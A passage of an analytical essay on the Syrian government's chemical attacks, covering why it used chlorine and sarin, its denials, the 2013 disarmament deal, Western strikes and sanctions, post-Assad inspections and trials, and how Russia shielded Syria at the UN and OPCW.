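The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, replied in February 2020 that the two men had not seen all the evidence. He said Henderson had never belonged to the fact-finding team, and that most of its analysis took place after the second inspector had left the organisation. This reply addressed their standing better than their arguments. The IIT gave a fuller reply after spending nearly two years on Douma, consulting outside experts and examining the staging theory. It concluded in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian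 air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders (OPCW, 2023).

The dissenters were right to complain that the final report did not discuss Henderson's assessment. Their alternative explanation is much weaker than their criticism, because it has to account for 43 bodies as well as two cylinders, and nobody has produced evidence of how rebels could have arranged both. Setting Douma aside still leaves nine other attributions by the JIM and the IIT.

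### Why the government used gas

The government was clearly under security pressure when several waves of attacks began, and fear of defeat explains their timing. In April 2014 rebels in Hama province threatened the highway that joins Damascus to Aleppo, and over three months government helicopters carried out at least 43 chlorine attacks on villages along it. In the spring of 2015 a rebel coalition captured Idlib city and drove the army out of nearly the whole province, and Honeyman and colleagues find that May 2015 had more chemical attacks than any other month of the war. When the air force attacked Kafr Zeita in October 2016, rebels had recently come within 13 kilometres of the airbase it depended on for operations in the region.

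But the government also used gas when it was winning. By early 2018 it had retaken Aleppo and surrounded Eastern Ghouta, and the rebels in Douma were trying to negotiate better terms of surrender. Nothing there threatened Assad's survival, so fear of defeat cannot fully explain the government's use of gas.

A shortage of soldiers could explain the attacks on both occasions, since an army with few infantry will look for ways to avoid assaults that would kill many of its soldiers. But in Idlib, gas did not fall mostly where the fighting was, as it should have if it was a substitute for soldiers. Of the 58 chlorine attacks that Schneider and Lütkefend attribute to the government between March and June 2015, only three hit contested areas. As the army retreated, the average distance between the target and the front grew from about one settlement to almost four. While up to 150 government fighters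 were trapped for a month in a hospital at Jisr al-Shoghour, helicopters gassed two villages five and six settlements behind the front.

This pattern is the best evidence that the attacks were collective punishment, meant to make life in opposition areas so unbearable that civilians would flee or turn against the rebels. The shortage of soldiers still matters, because a government that cannot occupy a town may use air attacks to empty it or break its residents' will to resist. The targets fit this explanation, since the five towns with the most attacks, which suffered a quarter of the total, were all opposition strongholds. A resident of Kafr Zeita reported that the government gassed the town whenever rebels advanced near Hama.

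The distance of the attacks from the front may not reveal their purpose. The weapons were too inaccurate to use close to the government's own troops, so any attack would tend to fall behind rebel lines, and some of the towns were also staging grounds for rebel fighters. These explanations are less convincing because helicopters were scarce, yet commanders kept sending them against remote mountain villages while their own front collapsed.

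Douma is the clearest case of gas attacks producing a political result. Rescue workers counted more than 23,000 projectiles fired at Eastern Ghouta in the 2018 campaign and only 19 chlorine attacks, but survivors spoke constantly of their fear of gas, which many remembered from 2013. Between bombardments, civilians demonstrated for a negotiated end to the campaign. The town surrendered the day after the chemical attack of 7 April, and a member of its negotiating committee said that fear of another had added to the pressure. Shelling and siege had already brought the town close to surrender, so gas probably hastened the surrender but was not its only cause.

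Honeyman and colleagues are more cautious than Schneider and Lütkefend. They accept that chemical attacks coincided with major offensives but do not infer a single strategy from this. Their caution is reasonable for attacks carried out by several units in different regions over more than six years, but less persuasive for Idlib in 2015, where the choice of targets also offers evidence of a strategy.

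None of these motives explains why the government relied on chlorine, but the figures Honeyman and colleagues compiled for government attacks suggest part of the answer.

| Agent | Attacks | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 225 | 238 | 5,209 |
| Sarin | 16 | 1,603 | 12,378 |
| BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 | 7 | 60 |
| Unidentified | 92 | 87 | 985 |

Sarin attacks killed about 100 people each on average and chlorine attacks about one, though Ghouta accounts for most of the sarin deaths. Schneider and Lütkefend argue that the government learned from this difference. After Ghouta, it faced the threat of American strikes and agreed to give up its chemical arsenal. It began the chlorine campaign in Hama after a lull of several months. Other governments responded mainly by sending investigators, and systematic chlorine attacks continued for four years. The government used sarin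 again in March 2017, in two small attacks on Ltamenah that went unpunished. It then used sarin at Khan Shaykhun, and the United States launched a missile strike within days. Researchers have recorded no sarin attack since. Western governments launched strikes after two attacks with high death tolls, Khan Shaykhun and Douma, but not after hundreds of smaller ones.

The timing fits this explanation well, but Syria's forces may instead have turned to chlorine because they had little else after the country declared and surrendered about 1,200 tonnes of chemicals in 2013 and 2014. Scarcity cannot be the whole reason, since the government kept enough sarin to use it three times in 2017. In May 2026 the OPCW reported finding dozens of chemical munitions that Assad's government had never declared, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Most likely, disarmament made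 sarin scarce and the lack of any serious penalty made chlorine attractive. Learning explains the choice of weapon and the scale of each attack, while collective punishment explains which towns the government attacked.

### Denial and a chemical with ordinary uses

The government broke the ban on chemical weapons without ever arguing against it. After it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, its diplomats continued to condemn the use of chemical weapons by anyone, anywhere and in any circumstances. When the JIM blamed it for the Khan Shaykhun attack, the Syrian Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected the report (2017) as the product of instructions from Washington and other Western capitals.

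The Syrian government claimed that rebels had staged the attacks, faked videos and trained civilians to act out symptoms. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) wrote to the government asking for details, received no answer, and investigated the claims anyway. One claim was that rebels had collected fragments of sarin bombs from an army testing range to plant as evidence, but the chemical munitions tested there had contained mustard gas.

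This kind of denial fits neither of Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's categories, because Syria disputed only the facts and did not claim that the ban was wrong or that it excluded chlorine. On the measures of a norm's robustness, the government's compliance collapsed while its public support for the rule remained complete. American lawyers had to produce a narrower definition of torture, which other governments could copy, but Assad's officials produced no comparable argument.

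The Syrian government could deny chlorine attacks more easily than sarin attacks. Once Syria had declared its sarin, any later trace of it was evidence that the government had broken its commitments, and the IIT could match the sarin at Ltamenah to the government's formula. Finding chlorine did not prove a violation, because Syria could lawfully hold it without declaring it. The treaty's general purpose criterion covers the use of chlorine as a weapon, but proving such use is hard because investigators must show that a particular person released it on purpose, in a war zone that the accused government controls or bombards. Low death tolls also made denial easier, because attacks that killed nobody seldom made the international news.

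The rebels had no aircraft, so people in Kafr Zeita who heard a helicopter before the gas spread knew the government had sent it. The government could therefore terrify its opponents while denying the attacks abroad, which gave friendly foreign governments a reason to call the evidence inconclusive.

Syria's new rulers have abandoned Assad's denials. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) reports that they have given the OPCW records naming people who ordered the use of chemical weapons. The official who announced this put the deaths from chemical attacks at 3,234, well above the 1,935 in the think tank's data. The new authorities fought Assad and have an interest in making him look bad, so investigators will have to authenticate the records. If the orders are genuine, they may show what the commanders hoped to achieve, which researchers have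 so far had to infer from where the gas fell.

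## The outside response: threats, disarmament and missile strikes

The United States threatened the Syrian government before anyone had recorded a gas attack in the war. On 20 August 2012 President Barack Obama told reporters that his "red line" was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that crossing it would change his view of using force. The attack on Homs came four months later. By June 2013 the White House had concluded that Assad's forces had used sarin several times on a small scale, and it promised the rebels more military support.

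Richard Price, a historian of the chemical weapons taboo, argued on the political science site Good Authority (2017) that Assad may have taken this mild reaction as permission for larger attacks. Obama's wording had also left it unclear how much gas would bring a response. His threat may have kept the early attacks small, but it did not prevent them. The sarin attack on Ghouta followed on 21 August 2013, days after a UN team had arrived in Syria to investigate earlier reports.

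### The strike that did not happen

After Ghouta, Obama prepared to bomb Syria, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, wanted to join him. On 29 August the House of Commons rejected Cameron's motion by 285 votes to 272. Many members remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons made before the 2003 invasion. Two days later Obama announced that he favoured military action but would first ask Congress. He asked what message the United States would send if a dictator could "gas hundreds of children to death in plain sight and pay no price". Support in Congress was weak, and neither chamber held a full vote.

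On 9 September a reporter in London asked John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry answered that Assad could hand over his chemical weapons within a week. Russia, Assad's ally, took up the idea, and on 14 September Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, agreed on a plan to remove and destroy the arsenal. On 27 September the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to disarm by the middle of 2014. The resolution provided for measures against Syria if it failed to comply or if anyone there used chemical weapons again, but any measure needed another vote, and Russia could veto it.

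### What the deal achieved

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 October 2013 and declared 26 sites. Ships carried the most dangerous chemicals out of the country, and by 18 August 2014 crews had destroyed the declared stockpile offshore. Kimball (2026), in *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*, puts the total at 1,308 tonnes, more than the 1,200 tonnes in some other accounts. The OPCW, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013, verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

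Price argues that the deal removed far more of the arsenal than any military attack would have. Missiles can hit only the stores that planners have located, and bombing a sarin store can spread the agent. Inspectors could count the declared chemicals and track them until they were destroyed. The casualty figures also favour the deal. Although most recorded attacks came after it, most recorded deaths came before it, because Ghouta alone accounts for more than half of the war's known gas deaths.

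The threat of force made the disarmament deal possible. German's master's thesis, *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Norm Enforcement* (2014), examines why governments reacted more strongly to sarin in Syria than to earlier breaches of the ban. She credits both the convention, which supplied procedures for inspection and disarmament, and a power that could credibly threaten to enforce the ban but chose to hold back. Although Syria had not joined the treaty when its forces attacked Ghouta, the convention gave Washington and Moscow a ready-made method of disarmament, and fear of air strikes gave Assad a reason to accept it.

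That fear faded before the disarmament was complete. The chlorine campaign in Hama began in April 2014, while Syria was still shipping out its declared chemicals. The OPCW responded by announcing a fact-finding mission on 29 April, but the mission had no authority to name the attackers. The Security Council did not set up the JIM, which had that authority, until more than fifteen months later. The government had kept the helicopters, crews and airbases it needed for chlorine attacks, and it could still buy chlorine legally.

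Schneider and Lütkefend conclude from this that Assad escaped punishment and also used banned weapons successfully for strategic ends. He was able to expand his use of chlorine while surrendering most of his formal arsenal. On this reading, the deal helped teach Assad that Washington would tolerate chlorine.

Price accepts much of this criticism. He calls the weak response to chlorine a serious failure, since Syria was the first party to violate the convention by using chemical weapons, and he thinks it encouraged Assad to continue. But he blames what governments did after the deal, not the deal itself. His argument is stronger on the choice Obama faced in 2013, because a limited air strike would also have left Assad with chlorine, and probably with most of his sarin. The critics are right that the deal had no workable penalty. It provided for consequences if gas was used again, but left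 the decision to the UN Security Council, where Russia, Syria's main ally, had a veto.

### Whether the missile strikes deterred

American forces did attack after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, firing 59 cruise missiles three days later at Shayrat airbase, from which American officials said the attacking aircraft had taken off. Until then, President Donald Trump's administration had seemed uninterested in removing Assad. The week before the sarin attack, Secretary of State Rex Tillerson had said that the Syrian people would decide Assad's status, and Price suggests that this may have emboldened Assad. The IIT later found that the Syrian air force had already dropped sarin on Ltamenah on 24 March, before Tillerson spoke, which weakens Price's suggestion.

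The 2017 strike did not stop the use of chlorine. Government forces around Damascus had been firing chlorine rockets regularly since at least January 2017, and Schneider and Lütkefend trace their use up to the final offensive against Eastern Ghouta a year later. On 4 February 2018 a helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on the edge of Saraqib, in Idlib province. The attack on Douma followed two months later.

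The strike may have deterred further sarin attacks, since researchers have recorded none after Khan Shaykhun. Assad's forces may instead have run out of sarin, but discoveries since his fall make that less likely. In May 2026, inspectors found undeclared aerial bombs of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Searchers also found raw ingredients for sarin, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*, a republished news report. Assad therefore seems to have kept at least some of what he needed for another sarin attack without using it. However, sarin ingredients can deteriorate in storage, and the reports do not show how much was still usable.

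On 14 April 2018, a week after the Douma attack, the United States, Britain and France fired about a hundred missiles at three sites they linked to the chemical weapons programme. Chemical attacks then almost stopped, and the last recorded one was near Kbanah in May 2019.

By then the government had retaken most of the areas it had been attacking, so it had fewer reasons to use gas. But it kept fighting, and earlier peaks in chemical attacks had coincided with its major battles. Between December 2019 and March 2020 the army recaptured a large part of Idlib province, and Schneider and Lütkefend's dataset, updated in May 2020, includes no chemical attack from that offensive. This is the best evidence that the second strike deterred Assad. It is not conclusive, because in June 2018 the OPCW's members had also given the organisation the power to name perpetrators, so commanders may have feared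 exposure as well as missiles.

Neither strike did much damage to the units that carried out the chemical attacks. Schneider and Lütkefend recommended that Western governments target those units directly, beginning with the helicopters. Analysts at the defence publisher IHS Jane's estimated in July 2018 that only 10 to 15 of the air force's 51 transport helicopters of the relevant type still flew. Destroying them would also have reduced the ordinary barrel bombing, which killed far more civilians than chemical weapons did. But Russian forces shared some Syrian bases, and an attack on the helicopters could have killed Russians and widened the war. Western governments chose targets that limited this risk, so Assad had less to lose.

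### Sanctions and suspension

Western governments also used financial penalties. Less than three weeks after Khan Shaykhun, the US Treasury froze any American assets of 271 employees of the Scientific Studies and Research Center, the state agency that developed Syria's chemical weapons. The European Union listed Syrian officers and scientists that July. Chlorine attacks continued for the next nine months, so these measures had no visible effect on the government's conduct. They probably had little effect on scientists who worked for the state and had no money abroad. After Assad fell, the United States and the European Union lifted most of their economic sanctions on Syria in 2025, but the United States kept those on Assad and on people linked to chemical weapons.

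The OPCW took longer to restrict Syria's rights as a member. In July 2020, after the IIT had blamed the Syrian air force for the attacks on Ltamenah, its Executive Council gave the government 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, declare all the chemical weapons it still held, and clear up the gaps in its original declaration (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026). Syria did none of these, and in April 2021 the conference of member states suspended its voting rights and other privileges, a penalty that no member had faced before, according to Newsday (2026).

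The suspension came two years after the last recorded attack, so it cannot have helped stop the attacks. It also failed to make Assad disclose what he had hidden, and he had still met none of the three conditions when he fled in December 2024. It did deny his government a vote in the organisation investigating it, but this was a modest loss for a government that already faced heavy sanctions and depended on Russian and Iranian support.

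Syria's new government inherited the penalty. In November 2025 the conference let the Executive Council restore the country's rights "taking into account any progress made", so the new government did not have to meet every condition first. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) states that the decision responded to Syria's particular circumstances and set no precedent. The council restored the rights on 9 July 2026, citing a "change in circumstances" (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). It acted by consensus on a Qatari proposal sponsored by 67 states (Abdulghany, 2026, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*).

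### What inspectors found after Assad

Inspectors could judge the 2013 deal properly only after Assad had gone, though they had doubted his declaration from the start. The OPCW had raised 26 problems with it since 2014. By May 2026 inspectors had resolved seven, and the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. The organisation also had information that more than 100 sites, in addition to the 26 declared, might have played a part in the programme.

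OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20, at least four of which might have to be declared under the convention. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained traces of two chemical warfare agents. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders that Syria had reported to the OPCW disappeared before the inspectors could account for them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 forced the inspectors to leave Syria on 17 March, but they returned in the spring.

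In early May a team visited high-priority sites near the northern coast and in central Syria and found dozens of undeclared munitions. The Syrian ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said there were more than 70 rockets and bombs. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that they included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. In June Syria declared the empty munitions, a chemical used to make nerve agents, another production facility, and two sites where it was storing what the searchers had found.

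*The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting in September, records that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. The bombs were category three chemical weapons, a class that covers unfilled munitions and equipment, so the operation destroyed no poison. It was still the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of chemical munitions from Syria.

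The convention's member states met in The Hague from 23 to 27 November 2026. The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told them that in early November a team had identified more equipment that it believed had served to make or use chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). She and Syrian ministers had agreed to work faster so that Syria could eventually be treated like any other member. Raed al-Saleh, the Syrian minister for emergencies, announced that his country had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification and called it a historic turning point (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). Both accounts come from the Syrian state news agency, which has an interest in presenting the work as a success, but the UN's disarmament chief had described the destruction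 of the bombs in the same way two months earlier.

These discoveries confirm that Assad cheated, but they do not yet show that he kept an arsenal comparable to the one he gave up. The munitions found so far number in the dozens, and Syria declared them as empty. Most of the suspected sites remain unvisited, and some may turn out to have had no connection with chemical weapons. If the final count stays near this level, the deal will have removed the great bulk of Syria's arsenal but left its government with enough for a few sarin attacks, including the one on Khan Shaykhun. Because of those remnants, the word "disarmament" was misleading after 2014, when the OPCW could vouch only for what Syria had declared.

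The bombing that followed Assad's fall is also relevant to the 2013 choice between missile strikes and disarmament. After December 2024 Israel bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites, and its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said the aim was to keep the weapons from radicals. The strikes may have destroyed dangerous material, but Katoub told Arms Control Today that they were one reason the search had become harder, and that he did not expect Syria ever to produce a completely accurate declaration. Inspectors can compare an intact store with its paperwork, but they may be unable to establish what a bombed one held. This supports Price's preference for removal over bombing, though it also means that nobody will be able to measure exactly how much the 2013 deal missed.

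### Proceedings against Assad

Assad lives in Russia, and no court has tried him for a chemical attack. French investigating judges issued a warrant for his arrest over the Ghouta attack in November 2023, while he was still president. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because a serving head of state has immunity from foreign courts. Assad had lost office by then, and the judges soon issued another warrant.

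Syria's own courts moved faster, though on other charges. On 11 August 2026 the Fourth Criminal Court in Damascus convicted Assad in his absence of premeditated murder, including the murder of children, and of torture, arbitrary arrest and crimes against humanity, and sentenced him to death, according to Arab News' *Does Syria’s death sentence for Bashar Assad bring justice any closer?* (2026). The court also sentenced seven others to death, including his brother Maher. Only one of the eight defendants, the former security chief Atef Najib, was in the courtroom.

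The judges held that a former head of state has no immunity for such crimes. But by mid-November they had not published their reasoned judgment. In *A Verdict with No Public Record*, Abdulghany (2026) argues that nobody can properly assess the convictions without it. He also notes that the absent defendants, unlike Najib, cannot appeal to Syria's highest court. Abdulghany heads SNHR, which has documented the government's gas attacks for years, so his criticism does not come from sympathy for Assad.

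A second trial of Assad and 25 others opened at the same court in November. The reported charges include war crimes, torture, enforced disappearance and money laundering, but not the use of chemical weapons. Hamadeh (2026) reported in *Syrie : 26 accusés jugés à Damas pour crimes de guerre* that the judges adjourned the case until 1 December because the plaintiffs had not appeared. Syria's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council in September that his country was preparing its first court hearing on the use of chemical weapons.

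## How Russia shielded Syria

Russia voted for the Security Council's two main decisions on Syria's chemical weapons, Resolution 2118 in 2013 and Resolution 2235 on 7 August 2015. It had negotiated the disarmament deal in 2013, and the 2015 resolution created the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. *In Hindsight* (2017), an article by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, attributes the 2015 resolution largely to talks between Washington and Moscow. But in the autumn of 2017 Russia vetoed the JIM's renewal three times in less than four weeks, and the JIM closed.

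The 2013 deal spared Assad an American bombing campaign, so Russia had an obvious reason to support it. Russia's support for the JIM is harder to explain, because an honest investigation was likely to blame Assad. Russian diplomats may have expected the JIM to concentrate on rebels and jihadists. From the start, Russia and China pressed it to focus more on terrorist groups. The UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017), a verbatim record, shows that the Russian diplomat Safronkov described the JIM as a way to close a gap in the tools for investigating chemical terrorism.

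### From support to veto

Russia's attitude changed when the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) began to name perpetrators. In 2016 the JIM blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one attack with mustard gas. Russia called the conclusions unsubstantiated. It also argued that they were not definitive until Syria had investigated the attacks itself, which would have let the accused government decide when a finding became definitive. Syria told the JIM in October 2016 that it had opened such an investigation. A year later it had still not supplied the results, according to the JIM's *Seventh report* (2017).

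Russia agreed to renew the JIM in November 2016, after the Council had added wording about terrorist groups. But on 28 February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on the perpetrators the JIM had identified. On 12 April Russia vetoed a draft that condemned the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun and stressed Syria's duty to give investigators information about its air operations.

The JIM's mandate was due to expire in mid-November. The United States put renewal to a vote on 24 October, two days before the JIM published its findings on the Khan Shaykhun attack, so that members could judge the institution separately from its conclusions. Russia moved to delay the vote until 7 November but lost by four votes to eight, as UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel* reports. It then vetoed the draft, while saying that the JIM needed to continue. After the JIM blamed Syria for the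 attack, Russia refused any extension without changes to the JIM's methods.

A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

| Date (2017) | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | American draft, one more year | 11 | 2 (Russia, Bolivia) | 2 (China, Kazakhstan) |
| 16 November | Revised American draft, one more year | 11 | 2 (Russia, Bolivia) | 2 (China, Egypt) |
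| 16 November | Russian text tabled by Bolivia, one more year with new methods | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 17 November | Japanese draft, one more month | 12 | 2 (Russia, Bolivia) | 1 (China) |

The Russian text won only four votes, so it would have failed even without a veto. Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, blamed the countries that had voted against it and said that three permanent members had "effectively vetoed" it. The British ambassador complained that Russia wanted the JIM to listen only to witnesses Syria had approved. Security Council Report adds that Russia hurried its drafts towards a vote without negotiating them, which made some members doubt that it wanted to keep the JIM at all.

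Japan's draft is the best test of Russia's intentions. It would have extended the JIM for a month while the UN Secretary-General proposed changes to its structure and methods. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, pointed out that this provision was almost identical to one in Russia's own text. Nebenzia replied in the UN Security Council's *8107th meeting* (2017) that the Secretary-General could not reflect the members' views because they were "diametrically opposed". If Russia's main concern had been the JIM's methods, it would have lost very little by agreeing to a month of talks about them.

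On 10 April 2018, three days after the attack on Douma, Russia vetoed an American draft resolution to create a new investigative body. Twelve Security Council members had supported the draft.

### Testing Russia's objections

Russian diplomats complained that the JIM had never visited Khan Shaykhun. Safronkov said that foreign experts had reportedly been there the day after the attack, and that UN security officials had agreed on access with the groups in control. Edmond Mulet, the head of the JIM, answered that a visit was still too dangerous, as the UN's security department had warned of artillery fire, air strikes and remaining risks from the armed groups. The JIM also noted that a visit could endanger people who had helped it, and that the crater had been disturbed and then filled with concrete. It conceded that a visit would have been valuable, but by the autumn there was little left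 to examine.

Russia applied this standard unevenly. In the same report, the JIM blamed Islamic State for a mustard gas attack on the village of Umm Hawsh, although it had not visited that village either. Safronkov did not mention Umm Hawsh in his long speech against the report.

He had a better point about Shayrat, the airbase from which the United States believed the attack had been launched. A JIM team went there in October 2017 but took no samples, although he said it had the equipment. Mulet explained that the base covers about ten square kilometres and that a single chemical bomb would have left little to find. Samples would still have been worth taking, because the team was already there and a trace of sarin would have been important evidence. A negative result was likely, but it would not have cleared Syria.

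Safronkov also argued that the Syrian Su-22 on the radar track had passed too far to the side of the town to drop an unguided bomb on it. The JIM's case did not depend on that aircraft. The JIM could not establish the type of plane or where it had taken off, but it did establish, partly from Syrian information, that a Syrian aircraft had been in the immediate vicinity when bombs fell. It did not claim to have proof that a particular pilot dropped the sarin.

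Russia favoured the explanation that someone had set off a container of sarin on the road. Safronkov described the crater as rectangular and took this as a sign of a ground explosion, but one of the JIM's experts found it relatively circular. Several forensic institutes and two explosives specialists judged that an aerial bomb had most likely made the crater. A charge on the surface would have needed about ten kilograms of TNT to make the crater, yet a metal cabinet a few metres away had no significant holes. A large piece of metal was also buried too deep for an explosion at ground level. The experts could not completely rule out other causes.

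The chemical evidence was harder to explain away. Sarin contains impurities that depend on how its ingredients were made, and the Khan Shaykhun samples had the same impurities as the sarin ingredient that the OPCW had taken from Syria's stockpile in 2014. Safronkov suggested that someone might have copied the Syrian recipe to frame the government. Mulet said this would be very difficult even for someone who knew the exact composition, and that the process pointed to a chemical plant. Samples that the Syrian government itself had provided also contained these impurities. The JIM said that this evidence identified the origin of the ingredient but not who had released the sarin.

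Russia's most troubling evidence came from the JIM's own report. Hospital records showed that 57 of the 247 patients were admitted before the attack. The JIM did not investigate this and could not say whether it pointed to staging or to poor record-keeping in the chaos. It should have investigated, because the number is too large to dismiss. Even so, wrong admission times do not explain the crater or the sarin, and people faking an attack would have had good reason to record plausible times.

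Some members without Russia's stake in the outcome shared its doubts. Kazakhstan found the case against the Syrian air force "not thoroughly convincing", and Ethiopia thought the JIM had more work to do. Both voted to extend the JIM's mandate in November, Ethiopia partly because it wanted the remaining questions answered.

Nebenzia compared the accusations to those the United States had made about Iraq before the 2003 invasion (the UN Security Council's *8105th meeting* (2017)). Governments had good reason to remember Iraq, but that case supports trusting international inspectors over national intelligence agencies, and the JIM was a body of international inspectors.

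### How the shield worked

A banned act has consequences for the perpetrator when an investigator establishes who did it, other governments accept the finding, and an institution imposes a penalty. Russia interfered at each step by blocking investigations, offering rival accounts and attacking the investigators' credibility.

Russia used its Security Council veto to end the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) in 2017. When Douma was attacked the next year, nobody at the OPCW had the authority to say who was responsible, and the organisation did not name the attacker until January 2023, almost five years later. Any penalty also needed the Council's approval, so Russia could veto that too.

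Russia's rival accounts did not have to be true or even consistent to let governments that wished to avoid taking sides call the evidence disputed. In one speech Safronkov suggested both that the sarin might have been homemade and that someone might have synthesised it on the Syrian model, although a crude home product differs from a careful copy of an industrial one. He also proposed that rescue workers had filmed themselves at the crater before anyone put sarin in it. The British delegate complained that Russia moved from one theory to the next as each proved untrue.

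Russia tried to discredit the investigators as well as their report. Safronkov said that officials from countries hostile to Damascus held the key posts in the OPCW's fact-finding mission. He also suggested that the mission had timed its report on an earlier sarin attack to coincide with the Council's meeting. Nebenzia said the JIM's leaders had covered themselves "with shame". Governments that believed such charges could discount later findings without reading them. The JIM had some answers to the charge of bias. It had tested eight explanations, including ones that governments had put forward, and had interviewed staff from the Syrian airbase. Mulet also said that Syria had cooperated fully.

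Russia also took covert action against the OPCW. McLeish reports in *Chemical weapons*, a chapter of a yearbook on arms control, that on 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught Russian officers preparing to hack its networks in The Hague, and that the Dutch expelled them the same day. The OPCW was then dealing with both Douma and the poisoning in the English city of Salisbury, so the operation may not have been about Syria.

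### A way round the veto

No country has a veto in the conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members. In June 2018, eleven states called a special session, and Britain, with thirty co-sponsors, proposed that the OPCW itself should identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The proposal needed a two-thirds majority, according to al-bab's *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018). It passed on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, which did not count towards the total. The conference rejected five proposed amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes.

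The decision covered past and future attacks in Syria and led to the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT). It also required the director-general to propose a way to help any member that asked who had used chemical weapons on its territory.

Russia announced its "categorical disagreement" with letting the OPCW's staff attribute attacks. It argued that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against states and that attribution was part of that power. But naming a perpetrator does not by itself coerce anyone, and penalties need a separate decision. Iran objected that the CWC does not give the staff this task, and other opponents said that members would have to amend the treaty first. They were right that the CWC does not mention attribution. But a single negative vote defeats an amendment, so requiring one would have given Russia and Syria back the veto they had just lost.

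The decision weakened the consensus on which the OPCW had relied. The opponents included China, India and South Africa, which have little interest in protecting Syria's use of gas. Scroll.in's *India condemns use of chemical weapons but votes against decision* reports that India blamed "incomplete consultations". Russia later compared the OPCW to a sinking ship, according to Newstalk's *Russia has compared the global chemical weapons watchdog to a sinking ship*.

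The dispute then spread to the budget, because the new work needed money. In October 2018 the OPCW's Executive Council failed to adopt the 2019 budget, with 27 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. The full conference passed it in November by 99 votes to 27. It also rejected a proposal by Russia and China for a working group to review how the OPCW carried out the June decision, by 82 votes to 30. McLeish describes the strain on the organisation that year as unprecedented. But the members now had an investigator whose findings no single government could prevent, and those findings led to Syria's suspension in 2021.

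### The ban or its enforcement

Russia never argued that states were allowed to use chemical weapons. Safronkov began his criticism of the JIM by condemning their use "wherever it is done and by whomever". Russia would not have needed to claim that rebels had staged the attacks if it had thought gas acceptable. Nebenzia also argued that closing the JIM did not threaten the ban, because the ban rests on treaties that predate the JIM.

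Others thought the damage went further. On the day of the last veto, the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UN Security Council Vetoes are Normalizing Chemical Warfare* (2017) warned that the dispute was about much more than the JIM's technical merits. Haley told the Council that Russia "accepts the use of chemical weapons in Syria". By the measures of a norm's strength, these critics were wrong about concordance, because Russia and Syria both still said they supported the rule. They had a stronger case on third-party reactions, which Russia weakened and delayed.

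It is difficult to show that the vetoes led to more attacks. The government gassed Saraqib and Douma within five months of the JIM's closure, but it had also used chlorine and sarin while the JIM was operating. Russia had already vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and the sarin attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun followed within six weeks. The timing suggests that Assad felt safe, but other events that spring could also explain the attacks.

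The standard of proof Russia demanded was the greater danger to the ban. Russia wanted investigators to collect samples at the scene, under an unbroken chain of custody, in towns held by armed groups and under air attack. Few investigations in a civil war could meet that standard. If other states had accepted it, they might never have found a government guilty of breaking the ban, even with the ban fully in place. This resembles the "decomposing" of norms that Chafetz and Pozen describe, except that Russia tried to change the rules of evidence rather than the definition of the offence. In June 2018 most of the CWC members that voted refused to go along with Russia, which limited the harm.

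### Russia's position since Assad fell

Russia gave Assad refuge, but it no longer has his government to defend at the OPCW. In July 2026, days after the OPCW restored Syria's rights, the Russian mission in The Hague welcomed a political consensus on closing the Syrian chemical weapons file, as Sputnik Arabic's *روسيا ترحب بتوافق منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية بشأن إغلاق الملف الكيميائي السوري* (2026) reported. Russia can support closing the file without accepting any finding against Assad, and an early closure would suit it after years of disputing those findings. In November, inspectors were still looking for undeclared weapons.

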